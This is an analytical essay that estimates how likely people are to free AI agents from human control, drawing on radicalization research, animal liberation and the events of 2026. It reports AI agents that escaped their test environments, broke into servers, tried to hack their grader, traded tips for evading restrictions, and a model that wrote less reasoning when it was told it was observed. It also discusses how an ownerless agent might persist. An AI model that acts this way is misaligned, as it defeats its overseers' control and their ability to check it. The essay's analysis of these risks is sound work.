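The best-known leak of model weights didn't need an insider. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Academics and other researchers could apply for the weights for noncommercial use. About a week later, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. People who download a torrent also share pieces of it with one another, so Meta couldn't remove the files by shutting down one server.

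Somebody then suggested on Meta's code page that the company add the torrent link, to "save bandwidth". Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said it still thought its way of releasing the model balanced responsibility and openness. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In July, Meta gave away the weights of the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses, which suggests it didn't consider the leak a disaster.

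Nobody has publicly established who leaked LLaMA or why. The leaker left no known manifesto about AI rights or succession, and posted the model on a forum full of people who wanted to try it without asking Meta's permission. The likeliest motive was to share it, perhaps with some pleasure in annoying a large company. That is closer to e/acc's enthusiasm for open models than to a wish to liberate an AI. The leak also wasn't an attempt to free an agent, since everyone who downloaded the file controlled their own copy.

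A smaller leak in January 2024 seems to have had a similar motive. A compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mensch didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit Mistral.

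## How does conviction turn into action, and what usually stops it?

Most people who believe in a cause never break a rule for it, and whoever leaked LLaMA was not known to be acting for one. Psychologists who study political violence see this mismatch between opinion and action so often that some treat the two as separate subjects.

### Two pyramids

McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, describe one pyramid for opinion and another for action. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathisers and people who think violence for the cause is justified, to a few who feel personally obliged to commit violence. The action pyramid has people who do nothing at the bottom, then legal activists, then lawbreakers, and people who attack civilians at the top. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and being high in one doesn't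 mean being high in the other.

McCauley and Moskalenko's main example comes from polls of Muslims in the United States and Britain. At least 5% said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, which represents about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds have acted. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. The figure is rough, because a poll captures one moment while attacks add up over years, but even a large error would leave opinion a poor predictor of action.

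People also act without radical ideas. Some want revenge or status, and others follow a friend. A study of 172 people who took part in jihad against the West found that family and friendship ties were the key to how they got involved, and that some adopted the ideology only after joining. Similarly, a programmer who helps his girlfriend move her chatbot to a server he rents may have no opinion about machine rights.

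Someone who frees an AI agent may well do it alone. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that people who act alone are of two types. One has a grievance, few friends and often depression. The other, whom they call "caring-compelled", is fairly ordinary but has unusual sympathy for victims. Clayton Waagner, who twice closed abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats, turned to action as he held the body of his stillborn granddaughter. James, who tried to move ChatGPT into his basement, is closer to this second type, because he had a wife and a job and wanted to save someone. McCauley and Moskalenko accept that such people are a problem for their theory, because strong feeling seems to lead them straight from opinion to action.

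Signing a petition for AI rights is not necessarily a first step towards releasing an AI. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) cites surveys that found willingness to engage in legal activism and willingness to break the law to be separate dimensions. Many people who end up breaking the law began with something small and legal, but most people who begin that way go no further.

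### From intending to doing

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) gives some idea of how much people's behaviour would change if an essay or a chatbot convinced them that they ought to free an agent. It combined 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened some people's intention to do something, then compared their behaviour with a control group's. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but did more than only about 64% of them.

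Intentions look more powerful in studies that only correlate them with behaviour. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of .53 between what people intend and what they do, but some of that is habit, because people who already exercise also intend to exercise. A later set of experiments on physical activity, by Rhodes and Dickau, found an even larger gap, with intentions rising by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15.

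These are mostly legal things that a person can do in an afternoon. The gap between intention and action should be much wider for freeing an agent, which takes money, skill and weeks of work, so believers who think they will do it one day probably won't.

A specific plan helps people act on their intentions. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests in 2006 and found that people who decided in advance when, where and how they would act reached their goals considerably more often, with an effect of 0.65 standard deviations. ChatGPT gave James this kind of plan when it told him what to buy and which commands to paste. A believer is likely to get further with a helpful chatbot than with a pamphlet about machine rights, which can't provide such a plan.

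### Injustice, identity and belief in success

Protest researchers have studied what separates people who join a protest from those who only agree with it. *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined results from 182 samples of people and found three predictors of roughly equal strength.

| Predictor | Correlation with collective action, all measures | Correlation with actual behaviour |
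|---|---|---|
| A sense of injustice | .35 | .21 |
| Belief that the group can succeed | .34 | .25 |
| Identification with the group | .38 | .30 |

The first column combines behaviour with attitudes and stated intentions, so it overstates how well all three factors predict behaviour. Even group identity, the strongest predictor, accounts for only about 9% of the differences in people's behaviour (a correlation of .30, squared).

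Anger and resentment about an injustice correlated more strongly with action (.49) than did the judgment that something was unfair (.34). This makes successionists unlikely to free AI agents. They may think a future with AI in charge would be better, but few of them are angry on behalf of any AI that exists. Accelerationists get angry about regulation, but they can fight that by lobbying. Only believers in AI rights see an agent's captivity as itself an injustice.

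Doubt that a release would succeed probably deters well-informed people from trying one. Someone who knows how agents run will expect a host to close the account, or will see that one more copy of a public model changes very little. James was hopeful because he misunderstood where ChatGPT was running.

Identifying with a political movement correlated more strongly with action (.43) than identifying with a disadvantaged group did (.34). E/acc gives its followers a strong political identity, but one built around starting companies. An AI rights group might be more likely than e/acc to produce someone who frees an AI if its members came to see breaking rules on behalf of AIs as part of who they were, but so far they don't seem to see it that way.

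These studies are about people protesting, mostly in legal ways, against their own group's disadvantage, whereas a human who frees an AI acts for somebody else. Agostini and van Zomeren's larger synthesis from 2021 is more useful here. As *Cultural Logics of Honor, Face, and Dignity as Moderators of the Relationship* summarises it, they combined 1,235 effects from over 123,000 people and confirmed a fourth motive, moral conviction. Moral conviction correlated with actual behaviour at .36, no weaker than with intentions, although only ten samples measured behaviour. So a person who thinks it is wrong to own a mind seems more likely to act than one who thinks the universe would be better off with more minds in it.

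### Feeling at one with a chatbot

Identity fusion theory tries to explain why some people will risk far more than a protester does. It proposes that they feel a visceral oneness with a group or person, so a threat to the other feels like a threat to themselves. *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants. Fusion correlated .50 with extreme attitudes and intentions, such as willingness to fight or die for the group, while ordinary identification with the group correlated .37. Correcting for publication bias lowered the correlation for fusion to .46.

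People can also fuse with a group they don't belong to. In eight studies of this, the correlation was even higher, at .62. Some foreign fighters who had joined the Kurds felt more at one with them than with their own ethnic groups. This is a precedent for humans siding with AIs.

*When group membership gets personal* distinguishes local fusion, with people one knows, from extended fusion, with a large group of mostly strangers. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for months could develop something like local fusion with it. "AIs in general" are a much vaguer object of loyalty. So if people can fuse with chatbots, those most willing to make sacrifices will be the ones attached to a single persona, and they may have no interest in humanity's successors.

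There are good reasons to be cautious about applying these findings to AI. Varmann and colleagues included only fusion with humans, and most of their studies measured fusion and willingness at the same time, so they can't show which came first. People who say they would die for a group may not do it. In the unpublished studies, fusion was no better a predictor than ordinary identification. Fused people are supposed to stay loyal after bad news, but James gave up on Eu after reading one newspaper article. Someone who feels at one with a chatbot may also want above all to keep it, as the users who protested against the retirement of GPT-4o did.

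### People who open cages

Animal liberation is the closest precedent for freeing an AI on principle. Its supporters believe captive animals have rights, and some of them break in and take the animals out.

The British movement grew out of hunt sabotage, in which people disrupt fox hunts. In 1972 Ronnie Lee and some fellow saboteurs founded a group called the Band of Mercy. They damaged hunters' vehicles, then set fire to a half-built laboratory and took guinea pigs from a breeder. In 1975 Lee and another member, Cliff Goodman, went to prison for raiding a laboratory supplier. Lee came out more committed, and in 1976 he founded the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) with about 30 people. The ALF has no membership list, and any small group can act in its name if it follows a few guidelines, including taking care not to harm humans or animals.

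So the founders were friends who had already done something milder together, and they escalated over several years. Friendship also mattered in America, where Peter Young and Justin Samuel drove through the Midwest in 1997 opening cages at mink farms. But each friend was also a potential witness against the other, and Samuel later cooperated with prosecutors. Young went to prison in 2005 after seven years in hiding.

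The case most like a leak from an AI company happened in Hawaii in May 1977, when Kenneth LeVasseur and Steve Sipman, who worked at a University of Hawaii dolphin laboratory, released its two dolphins into the ocean. They needed no special skill because they already had access. At his trial for theft, LeVasseur wanted to argue that he had broken the law to prevent a greater evil to "another". The courts wouldn't allow this defense, partly because a dolphin didn't count as "another" under the law.

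Such people were extremely rare. In 1993 the US Departments of Justice and Agriculture told Congress they had counted 313 incidents against farms, laboratories and other animal businesses between 1977 and mid-1993. Many of these were vandalism or threats, but even if all of them had been releases by five people each, that would make only about 95 participants a year.

A Gallup poll in 2003 found that 25% of Americans thought animals deserved exactly the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation. There were roughly 190 million adults in 1993, so the same share would be about 48 million sympathisers, of whom at most one in 500,000 took part in an incident each year. Most of those sympathisers ate meat, so the poll may be a poor measure of conviction. Polls in the 1990s found that about 1% of adults were vegetarian. If we count only those 1.9 million people as believers, the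 rate rises to one in 20,000. Unreported incidents would raise both rates, but less generous assumptions about what the 313 incidents involved would lower them.

### What became of the animals

Many animals taken in laboratory raids went to homes and sanctuaries. In 1985, Animal Liberation Front activists took hundreds of animals from the University of California, Riverside, including Britches, an infant monkey whose eyes researchers had sewn shut. He ended up in a sanctuary. Other activists work openly, film themselves and argue their case in court. In 2022, a Utah jury acquitted two activists who had taken two piglets from a huge pig farm.

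But a rescued piglet doesn't become free in the sense used for agents here, because a kinder keeper now feeds it, takes it to the vet and decides where it sleeps. The closest equivalent for an AI is moving it to an owner who treats it better.

The animals that nobody controlled afterwards mostly did badly. The laboratory never recovered the Hawaiian dolphins, which had spent years in captivity and probably died. In August 1998 activists released about 6,000 mink from a farm in the New Forest in England. People shot or trapped many of them, and other mink killed hens and wild birds. In November 2022 someone released tens of thousands of mink from a farm in Ohio. Staff recaptured most of them, but about 10,000 were still missing at first, and many died on the roads. Farmed mink don't know how to live in the wild, and any that survive harm the local wildlife.

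Activists who cared about the animals as individuals found people to keep them, while those who simply opened the cages usually got them killed. An AI agent that nobody controls seems to face a similar risk to the released mink, because it could be shut down if its server bill isn't paid at the end of the month.

### Where the parallel fails

Some of the differences make AI releases less likely. Almost anyone who sees a monkey with its eyes sewn shut will believe it is suffering. A believer in AI suffering can point only to text that a model would produce whether or not it felt anything. Another difference is that taking a dog from a laboratory rescues the dog, while starting an open-weight model on a rented server rescues nobody. The company's copies keep running, and the liberator has created another AI that needs looking after.

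Animal liberators also had an existing community, the hunt saboteurs, who had learned to trust one another over years of disrupting hunts together. By contrast, users of spiral personas mostly know one another from Reddit, and James knew nobody who shared his plan.

Other differences make AI releases easier than mink releases. One person can do everything from home without breaking in anywhere, and starting an agent may not be a crime in itself, even if something the agent does later is. The release is also harder to notice, because copying a public file leaves nothing missing, whereas a mink farmer will find empty cages. One success could also matter far more, because an agent might rent more computers and copy itself onto them.

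### Violence by AI's opponents

Most of the people who attacked someone over AI in 2026 opposed it. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and someone opened fire on the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the AI industry from the inside, discussed both attacks with the podcast host Qureshi in June.

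Sun thinks such violence grows out of powerlessness. When factories automated in the twentieth century, unions could bargain over wages and safety. An office worker whose boss replaces her with AI usually has no union, so her anger goes into online campaigns or, in rare cases, violence. Sun may be right that having someone to negotiate with helps, but some of the bloodiest conflicts in American industry were strikes by organised workers.

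The research on protest fits AI's opponents much better than it fits AI's admirers. Opponents fear for their own jobs or lives, and people feel that kind of injustice strongly. They can name the person responsible, and a petrol bomb takes no expertise. An opponent could also easily think that nobody else will act, since the companies are openly building what he fears.

Even so, nearly all people who worry about technology ending the human race are peaceful. YouGov found that 41% of Americans have this worry, which implies over 100 million adults. The contrast is also imperfect, because Jonathan Gavalas's alleged attempt to free a chatbot could have killed someone too.

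### Why most believers do nothing

The beliefs of AI's admirers can give them good reasons not to act. If succession is inevitable, nobody has to bring it about. Van Zomeren and colleagues describe an argument by the psychologist Robert Folger that too much faith in a cause weakens the sense of injustice, because people expect change with or without their help. This is an argument rather than an empirical result, and many Marxists are a counterexample, since they thought socialism was inevitable and still risked their lives for it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen explained that this could make sense because socialism might be inevitable precisely because enough workers would have good reasons to fight for it. But that still doesn't give any one worker a reason to fight if enough others will. Revolutionaries also had a reason not to let their comrades down, which a lone successionist lacks.

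The AI industry is also already doing the work that believers in succession want done, and it pays well. Sun told Qureshi about a man at a conference who worried less about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge. Another influential person said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what happened to humans next year. Sun doesn't think these views are common at AI companies, but people there who hold them already serve their cause by doing their jobs. This reason doesn't restrain anyone who thinks today's models are prisoners, because they see the industry as holding the models captive.

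Many people may also not believe what they say strongly enough to act on it. Someone can call AI a god to shock his parents, amuse his friends or show which side he is on. According to Sun, caution about AI has become embarrassing in parts of Silicon Valley, and people gain status from companies that promise to replace all human labour. Talk of welcoming our successors could earn admiration for the same reason.

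The Pizzagate conspiracy theory shows how wide this gap can be. According to the theory, which spread in 2016, powerful Democrats were holding children captive at a pizzeria in Washington. In a poll that December, about 9% of American voters said that Hillary Clinton was connected to a child sex ring there, which would be more than ten million people. One man drove to the restaurant with a rifle to rescue the children, found none and surrendered. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier points out that other believers left the pizzeria one-star reviews, which would have been a bizarre response if they had really thought that children were locked inside.

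Inaction doesn't prove that believers are insincere. Many people sincerely think that factory farming is a horror and do nothing about it. They may be afraid, busy or unsure that they could help. But believers who don't act stay at level 0 whatever their reason, so their sincerity doesn't change the forecast.

Finally, a believer may lack the means. Humam al-Balawi, who bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, had called for jihad online for months but didn't act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. McCauley and Moskalenko use his case to argue that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people act. James had the motive but couldn't reach the model he wanted. Lack of means could also disappear faster than the other reasons for inaction, because better software and cheaper hardware can supply the means even if no one's convictions change.

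### A rough estimate

It is possible to put these factors together by multiplying four numbers:

successful releases a year = believers × share who try each year × share of those with the means × share of those attempts that work

"Believers" here means American adults who sincerely think some existing AI should be outside human control, for whatever reason. "Work" means the agent is still running a year later with nobody able to stop it. Nobody has measured any of the four numbers, so each has a low and a high estimate.

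| Factor | Low | High | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 300,000 | 4.5 million | A guess that 1% of 29 million, or 10% of 45 million, adults who think sentient AIs already exist also want them outside human control |
| Share who try each year | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 20,000 | The rates for animal liberation, among sympathisers and among vegetarians |
| Share of those with the means | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 | A guess. The low figure assumes experienced engineers only, and the high one that AI tools do most of the setting up |
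| Share of those attempts that work | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | A guess. The low figure assumes that hosts notice or money runs out, and the high one that the liberator prepays and hides well |

In the low case, 300,000 believers make 0.6 attempts a year. One in 100 of those attempts is by someone with the means, and one in 1,000 of these succeeds, which gives about one success every 170,000 years. In the high case, 4.5 million believers make 225 attempts a year. About 56 of those are by people with the means, and between five and six of these succeed.

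The known cases suggest that the truth lies between the low and high cases. James, Joe Ceccanti and, if the lawsuit is right, Gavalas all tried to free a chatbot in 2025. Three attempts in one year is more than the low case allows, unless illness explains them better than conviction. But nobody has publicly documented a working agent that a believer set free. If the high case has applied for even a year or two, several such agents should already exist, although any that hid successfully might not be known.

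The share who try lowers the total most, since it is by far the smallest factor in both columns. The share of attempts that work adds the most uncertainty, because its two values differ by a factor of 100, compared with 25 for the share who try, 25 for the means and 15 for the number of believers. A good test of how long an ownerless agent lasts would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of believers.

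The last two factors also depend on technology. If anyone could set up an agent and every attempt worked, the low case would rise from one success in 170,000 years to one about every 20 months, and the high case would rise to 225 a year, even if the number of believers stayed the same.

Multiplying the factors assumes they are unrelated, which they probably aren't. People who understand language models well enough to release an agent are less likely to make James's mistake about where the model is, so the share who are able to release one may be lower among those who try than among believers in general. But engineers who share a cause tend to know one another, and a few of them working together could make several attempts and learn from each failure. A small group of friends can account for most of what a movement of millions does. The ALF, for example, began with about 30 people.

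## Which events could push believers from conviction to action?

Even a committed group of friends usually needs a reason to act now. A triggering event is one that moves a person who already believes to a higher level of action. Clayton Waagner's triggering event was a death in his family, which no outsider could have predicted. Public events are easier to watch for, and one could reach thousands of believers on the same day.

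An event can push believers to act by causing outrage, if they feel that somebody is wronging an AI, or urgency, if the chance to act seems about to disappear. It can give them permission, when someone with authority tells them they were right. It can also create an opportunity for someone who had the motive but not the means. If an event angers believers without giving them the means to free an AI, they will mostly respond with petitions.

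### What happened in 2026

Several events in 2026 could push believers to act. In February, OpenAI retired GPT-4o for the second time. From about May, thousands of the company's experimental agents found that they could write to DseWiki, an old German website about programming. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026) reports that they made some 18,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, swapping tips for completing their tests and getting around restrictions. In July, similar agents used a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software to reach the internet, then broke into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models.

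According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the research group METR investigated the attack and found that the agents had also tried to break into the program that graded them. OpenAI said the agents had no goals of their own and were aggressively pursuing the hacking exercises it had set them. Nobody had deliberately let them out.

The companies then slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators inside every leading company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the rate of progress,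 and an attempt to coordinate with China.

Another OpenAI model got out of its test environment on 20 September, and the company paused that one too, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *What Also Happened*. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

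### A ban or an enforced pause

A ban on advanced AI would hit accelerationists hardest, because it would forbid the work they most want people to do. Some successionists might fear that the ban would be permanent. Both would have a reason to act before it took effect.

The best precedent comes from encryption. In January 1991, a bill in the US Senate included a passage saying that communications companies should make sure the government could read their customers' messages. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist, hurried to finish his encryption program, PGP, and gave it away that June, while this was still clearly legal in the US. Other people then spread it across the internet. The passage never became law, but by then nobody could have recalled the program. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years over its export and then dropped the case.

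So the threat of a ban can lead someone to release software permanently. But PGP was a tool, and everyone who downloaded it controlled their own copy. An accelerationist who followed Zimmermann's example would publish a model's weights, and would need a further reason to set up an agent that nobody controlled. A badly designed ban could create that reason if it punished anyone who ran a powerful model, because the police would have nobody obvious to arrest for an agent without an owner.

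The pauses of 2026 were only a mild test of this, because they were voluntary and lasted weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), they were so short because a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to go first. OpenAI released Astra even though its testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

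Opponents of slowing down mostly argued about who would benefit. The investor David Sacks, whom Trump chose in 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". In his reply, which The Indian Express quotes, he said that they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, and that demanding their favourite regulations as a condition of stopping would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal a cartel. Neither man claimed that a pause would wrong an AI, so someone who agreed with them would have a reason to fight a law but not to free an agent.

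Some accelerationists may not even oppose a pause. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the writer Venkatesh Rao posted *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026). Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", gives his position. It adapts a soldiers' saying that people who move carefully arrive sooner, because they don't have to stop and fix their mistakes. The events of 2026 fit the saying. According to thezvi, OpenAI notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' behaviour, and it and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them. An accelerationist could reasonably think that going slower in the spring would have allowed faster progress in the autumn.

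Rao hadn't joined the safety movement. Four days later, he published a post under the line "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems". EA is effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. In October, he compared "AI panic" to the anxiety that came with early capitalism. His example shows that a person can dislike the people asking for a pause and still find an accelerationist reason to accept one.

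Some people who want AI to go fast never wanted anything very extreme. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter's critics said they wanted AI to go fast, but thezvi observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the speed they have in mind is fast only by historical standards. People who expect a few decades of unusually quick economic growth are less likely to see a delay as a cosmic tragedy.

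Accelerationists also had powerful allies. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express, and Leicht's *Failing the Future* refers to the "political bruisers" the accelerationist camp employs. People who can win in Washington don't need to break the law, so a ban passed despite their opposition would be a much harder test than anything in 2026. If governments enforced such a ban for a year and nobody responded by leaking weights or trying to set up an ownerless agent, this trigger would look weak.

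### The withdrawal of a loved model

Retiring a model can upset people who have never heard of accelerationism. Protests in August 2025 persuaded OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, but in late January 2026 the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which, given ChatGPT's size, could have been several hundred thousand people.

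They had about two weeks' notice, which should have created urgency as well as outrage. The date was the day before Valentine's Day, which users with an AI partner found especially cruel. They signed petitions, cancelled subscriptions and filled the live chat of an interview with Sam Altman with messages about GPT-4o, but OpenAI still retired the model. Some copied their companions' instructions and old conversations into other chatbots, and others asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights.

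This is probably the best natural experiment on any of the triggers, because so many people cared about one particular model and knew exactly when they would lose it. Their known responses were advocacy, which is level 1, and moving a character to another company's model, which does not set any AI free. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done much more, since the weights were on its servers.

The request for the weights shows that some of these users would run GPT-4o themselves if they could, and they would then be able to shut it down. An owner who loves a model and has it safely at home has little reason to make it earn the money to keep itself running. The trigger would look more dangerous if a company retired a popular open-weight companion from its app and some users, afraid that they too might one day have to switch it off, tried to set up copies that could cover their own running costs.

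### An AI's plea for help

A plea from an AI could move people who are attached to one chatbot as well as people who believe in AI rights. It causes both outrage and urgency, because somebody seems to be suffering now. James, who tried to move ChatGPT into his basement, and Blake Lemoine, who introduced LaMDA to a lawyer, both acted after conversations in which they thought they had found a person.

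Even an unconvincing plea can affect strangers. In a 2018 experiment at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, Aike Horstmann and colleagues asked people to switch off a small humanoid robot after a session with it. The robot objected and begged 43 of them to leave it on, and 13 did. They gave up nothing by doing so and had met the robot only minutes before, so the experiment is better evidence of how readily people feel sympathy than of what they would sacrifice.

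An AI's public plea for freedom seems less likely to push believers to act. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, wrote "I want to be free" in a conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, and the New York Times published the transcript. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. Sydney's fans responded with the slogan "Free Sydney", often as a joke, but there is no record of anyone trying to take the model.

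Part of the explanation may be that each reader could leave the rescue to others. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. Someone who reads a transcript in a newspaper is one of millions of readers, whereas a user chatting privately with a persona is in the position of the only listener.

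A chatbot can plead with a user in private without any change in the outside world, which also makes this trigger hard to predict. The trigger would look weak if pleas were common in chat logs and the users who received them hardly ever did anything except reply.

### Wishes for the escaped agents

The escape of OpenAI's agents gave believers something new, a group of real AIs that had got past their makers. Some people responded almost religiously. In *We Create Gods, Deny Them, Rebel Against Them, Then Pray to Them*, the blogger Rye (2026) describes social media posts in which people made wishes to the agents. They hoped the agents would break into archives and release documents that could bring down a regime, or get into the healthcare system and approve an operation the poster had needed for years. Rye doesn't quote or count these posts, so the essay is better evidence that people made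 such wishes than of how common they were.

The people making wishes wanted the agents to rescue them. In the wishes Rye describes, no one offered the agents a server or money. Rye compares the wishes to letters to a distant king, and thinks they reveal more about institutions that had refused people than about any theology. Someone can ask an escaped AI for a favour without thinking that AIs should be free.

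Rye also thinks that people online merged two separate stories, treating the agents that broke into Hugging Face and an unreleased OpenAI model as a single rebel AI. OpenAI described the model in a report published on 16 September. Partway through training, it had started adding strange instructions to its own notes. It described itself as "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots" and as answerable to no company or government. OpenAI found no effect on how the model behaved and couldn't reproduce the text in any model then in use.

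That rebel would appeal to a liberator, but it has already escaped, so at most it needs somewhere to hide. Helping it hide could take little effort. Some of the agents on DseWiki made backup pages in case moderators deleted their posts, so a sympathetic moderator could have helped them by not deleting anything, though there is no sign that any did.

The escape seems to have moved AI's opponents much more than its admirers. On a podcast published by ChinaTalk, Jasmine Sun said that people had heard talk of extinction for years but woke up when they saw a real company get hacked because OpenAI couldn't control its own agents. The host, Jordan Schneider, said his mother had asked whether she should hide some money under her mattress. Another guest, Nathan Lambert, wasn't surprised that a model told to hack had hacked. A believer who accepts Lambert's view has no reason to see the model as a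 prisoner who needs help, because it was doing the exercises it was given, if too well.

### A verdict on consciousness

An official finding that an AI is conscious would matter most to people who already suspect it. They would feel freer to act because others could no longer dismiss them as cranks so easily. The finding could also persuade some of the many Americans who aren't sure whether sentient AIs exist.

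Experts have already reached a similar verdict on animals. In 2021, a review for the British government, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, found strong evidence that octopuses and crabs are sentient, and recommended that the law treat lobsters and their relatives as sentient too. Parliament covered all of these animals in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. People who cared about lobsters used the finding to ask for better laws on how they are killed, and there was no wave of raids to free them from restaurant tanks.

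Experts have so far offered only probabilities that AI is conscious. In 2025, Kyle Fish, whom Anthropic had hired to study the welfare of its models, put the chance that Claude or another current model was conscious at about 15%. That is a remarkable number for a model that millions of people use every day, but it mostly led to articles and arguments. A finding of 90% from a national academy of sciences could have a bigger effect. It would also make courts and legislatures more likely to listen, which would give believers a legal way to help. The dangerous case would be a clear finding that governments and companies then ignored. If AI rights groups responded only with lawsuits even then, expert findings would be a weak trigger for freeing AI agents.

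### Proof of mistreatment

Proof that a company was mistreating an AI would cause outrage among the same people. Proof of cruelty has had strong effects in the animal movement. In 1981 Alex Pacheco, a co-founder of the campaign group PETA, took a job at a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, and photographed monkeys living in filth with untreated wounds. Police raided the laboratory, and the case made PETA famous. Three years later, members of the Animal Liberation Front stole about 60 hours of videotape from a University of Pennsylvania laboratory where researchers were inflicting head injuries on baboons. PETA made the tapes into a film, activists occupied government offices, and the government suspended the laboratory's funding.

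In both cases, though, activists who were already willing to take risks provided the proof. It then led many more people to act, mostly by protesting and lobbying. The most likely AI equivalent would be a believer inside a company who leaks records of how its AI was trained, prompting many more people to write to Congress.

It is also harder to say what would count as proof. In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini sometimes got stuck while fixing code and wrote "I am a disgrace" dozens of times in a row. In a person, this would look like a sign of serious distress, but Google called it a looping bug, and most people who shared the screenshots seem to have found them funny. 80,000 Hours reports that in one test, GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A believer might think the model was a prisoner hiding its thoughts, while a safety researcher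 would conclude that it had become harder to check.

These reactions suggest that evidence of mistreatment will have little effect until people accept that AIs can be mistreated. After a credible finding that AIs are conscious, the same screenshots might cause real anger. But if that anger led only to boycotts, the screenshots would still be a weak trigger for setting AI agents free.

### A claim that general AI has arrived

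If a company announced that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), successionists and devotees would care most. They might feel that this AI was finally worth freeing, or that they had to win its favour before everyone else did.

People who think a great arrival is close have often made sacrifices for it. Followers of the American preacher William Miller came to expect Christ's return on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops in the fields or gave away their belongings. But they were preparing themselves for an event they thought God would bring about, and they mostly waited for it together. Any followers Levandowski has could also prepare themselves and wait.

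Announcements about AI also tend to start arguments. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize problem about the mathematics of fluid flow. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, took the claim as a sign of how far ahead the leading American companies were. Later that autumn, when Noahpinion published *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, commentators were debating whether AI would soon improve itself without human help. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, while others argued that new ideas in AI research were getting harder to find.

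If METR is right, a successionist acting alone has even less to contribute. The New Indian Express reports Amodei's warning that within 6 to 12 months a slightly more capable swarm could seize the internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, someone who would welcome that also has less to contribute, because they only have to wait. This already looks like a weak trigger, and it would look weaker still if a claim of AGI that most experts accepted led only to celebrations.

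### Leaked weights and easier tools

A new tool lets people do what they already wanted to do, and they tend to use it quickly. Auto-GPT appeared on 30 March 2023, and the ChaosGPT video was on YouTube six days later. People reportedly registered thousands of Automaton agents within days of Automaton's launch. Tool releases have led more people to give agents hardware or money than any other kind of event, although most of those people seem to have been curious or hoping for a profit.

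A leak of model weights would probably matter less than a better tool, because a believer who missed the leak could wait a few months for an open-weight model nearly as good. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents in the Hugging Face attack copied private test data into a public dataset, and OpenAI isolated the weights of the model involved, so the attack was not a leak of weights.

Cryptocurrency offers a closer precedent for software that nobody can stop. In May 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where payments on Ethereum come from, gave up their power to change it. When the US government imposed sanctions on it in August 2022, its website disappeared for a time, but the program kept working. The developers had acted partly because they believed people have a right to financial privacy.

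Nobody had to rent a server to keep Tornado Cash running, because every computer that helps run Ethereum keeps a copy of its small, fixed program. A language model is far too large to run that way, so someone has to rent a machine for it. A tool that solved this problem and let an ordinary user start an agent and give up the off switch in an afternoon would give believers the opportunity they now lack. If such a tool were popular for a year and nearly all its users kept the off switch, that would show that a lack of means hadn't been stopping many people.

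### A call from a leader or an AI

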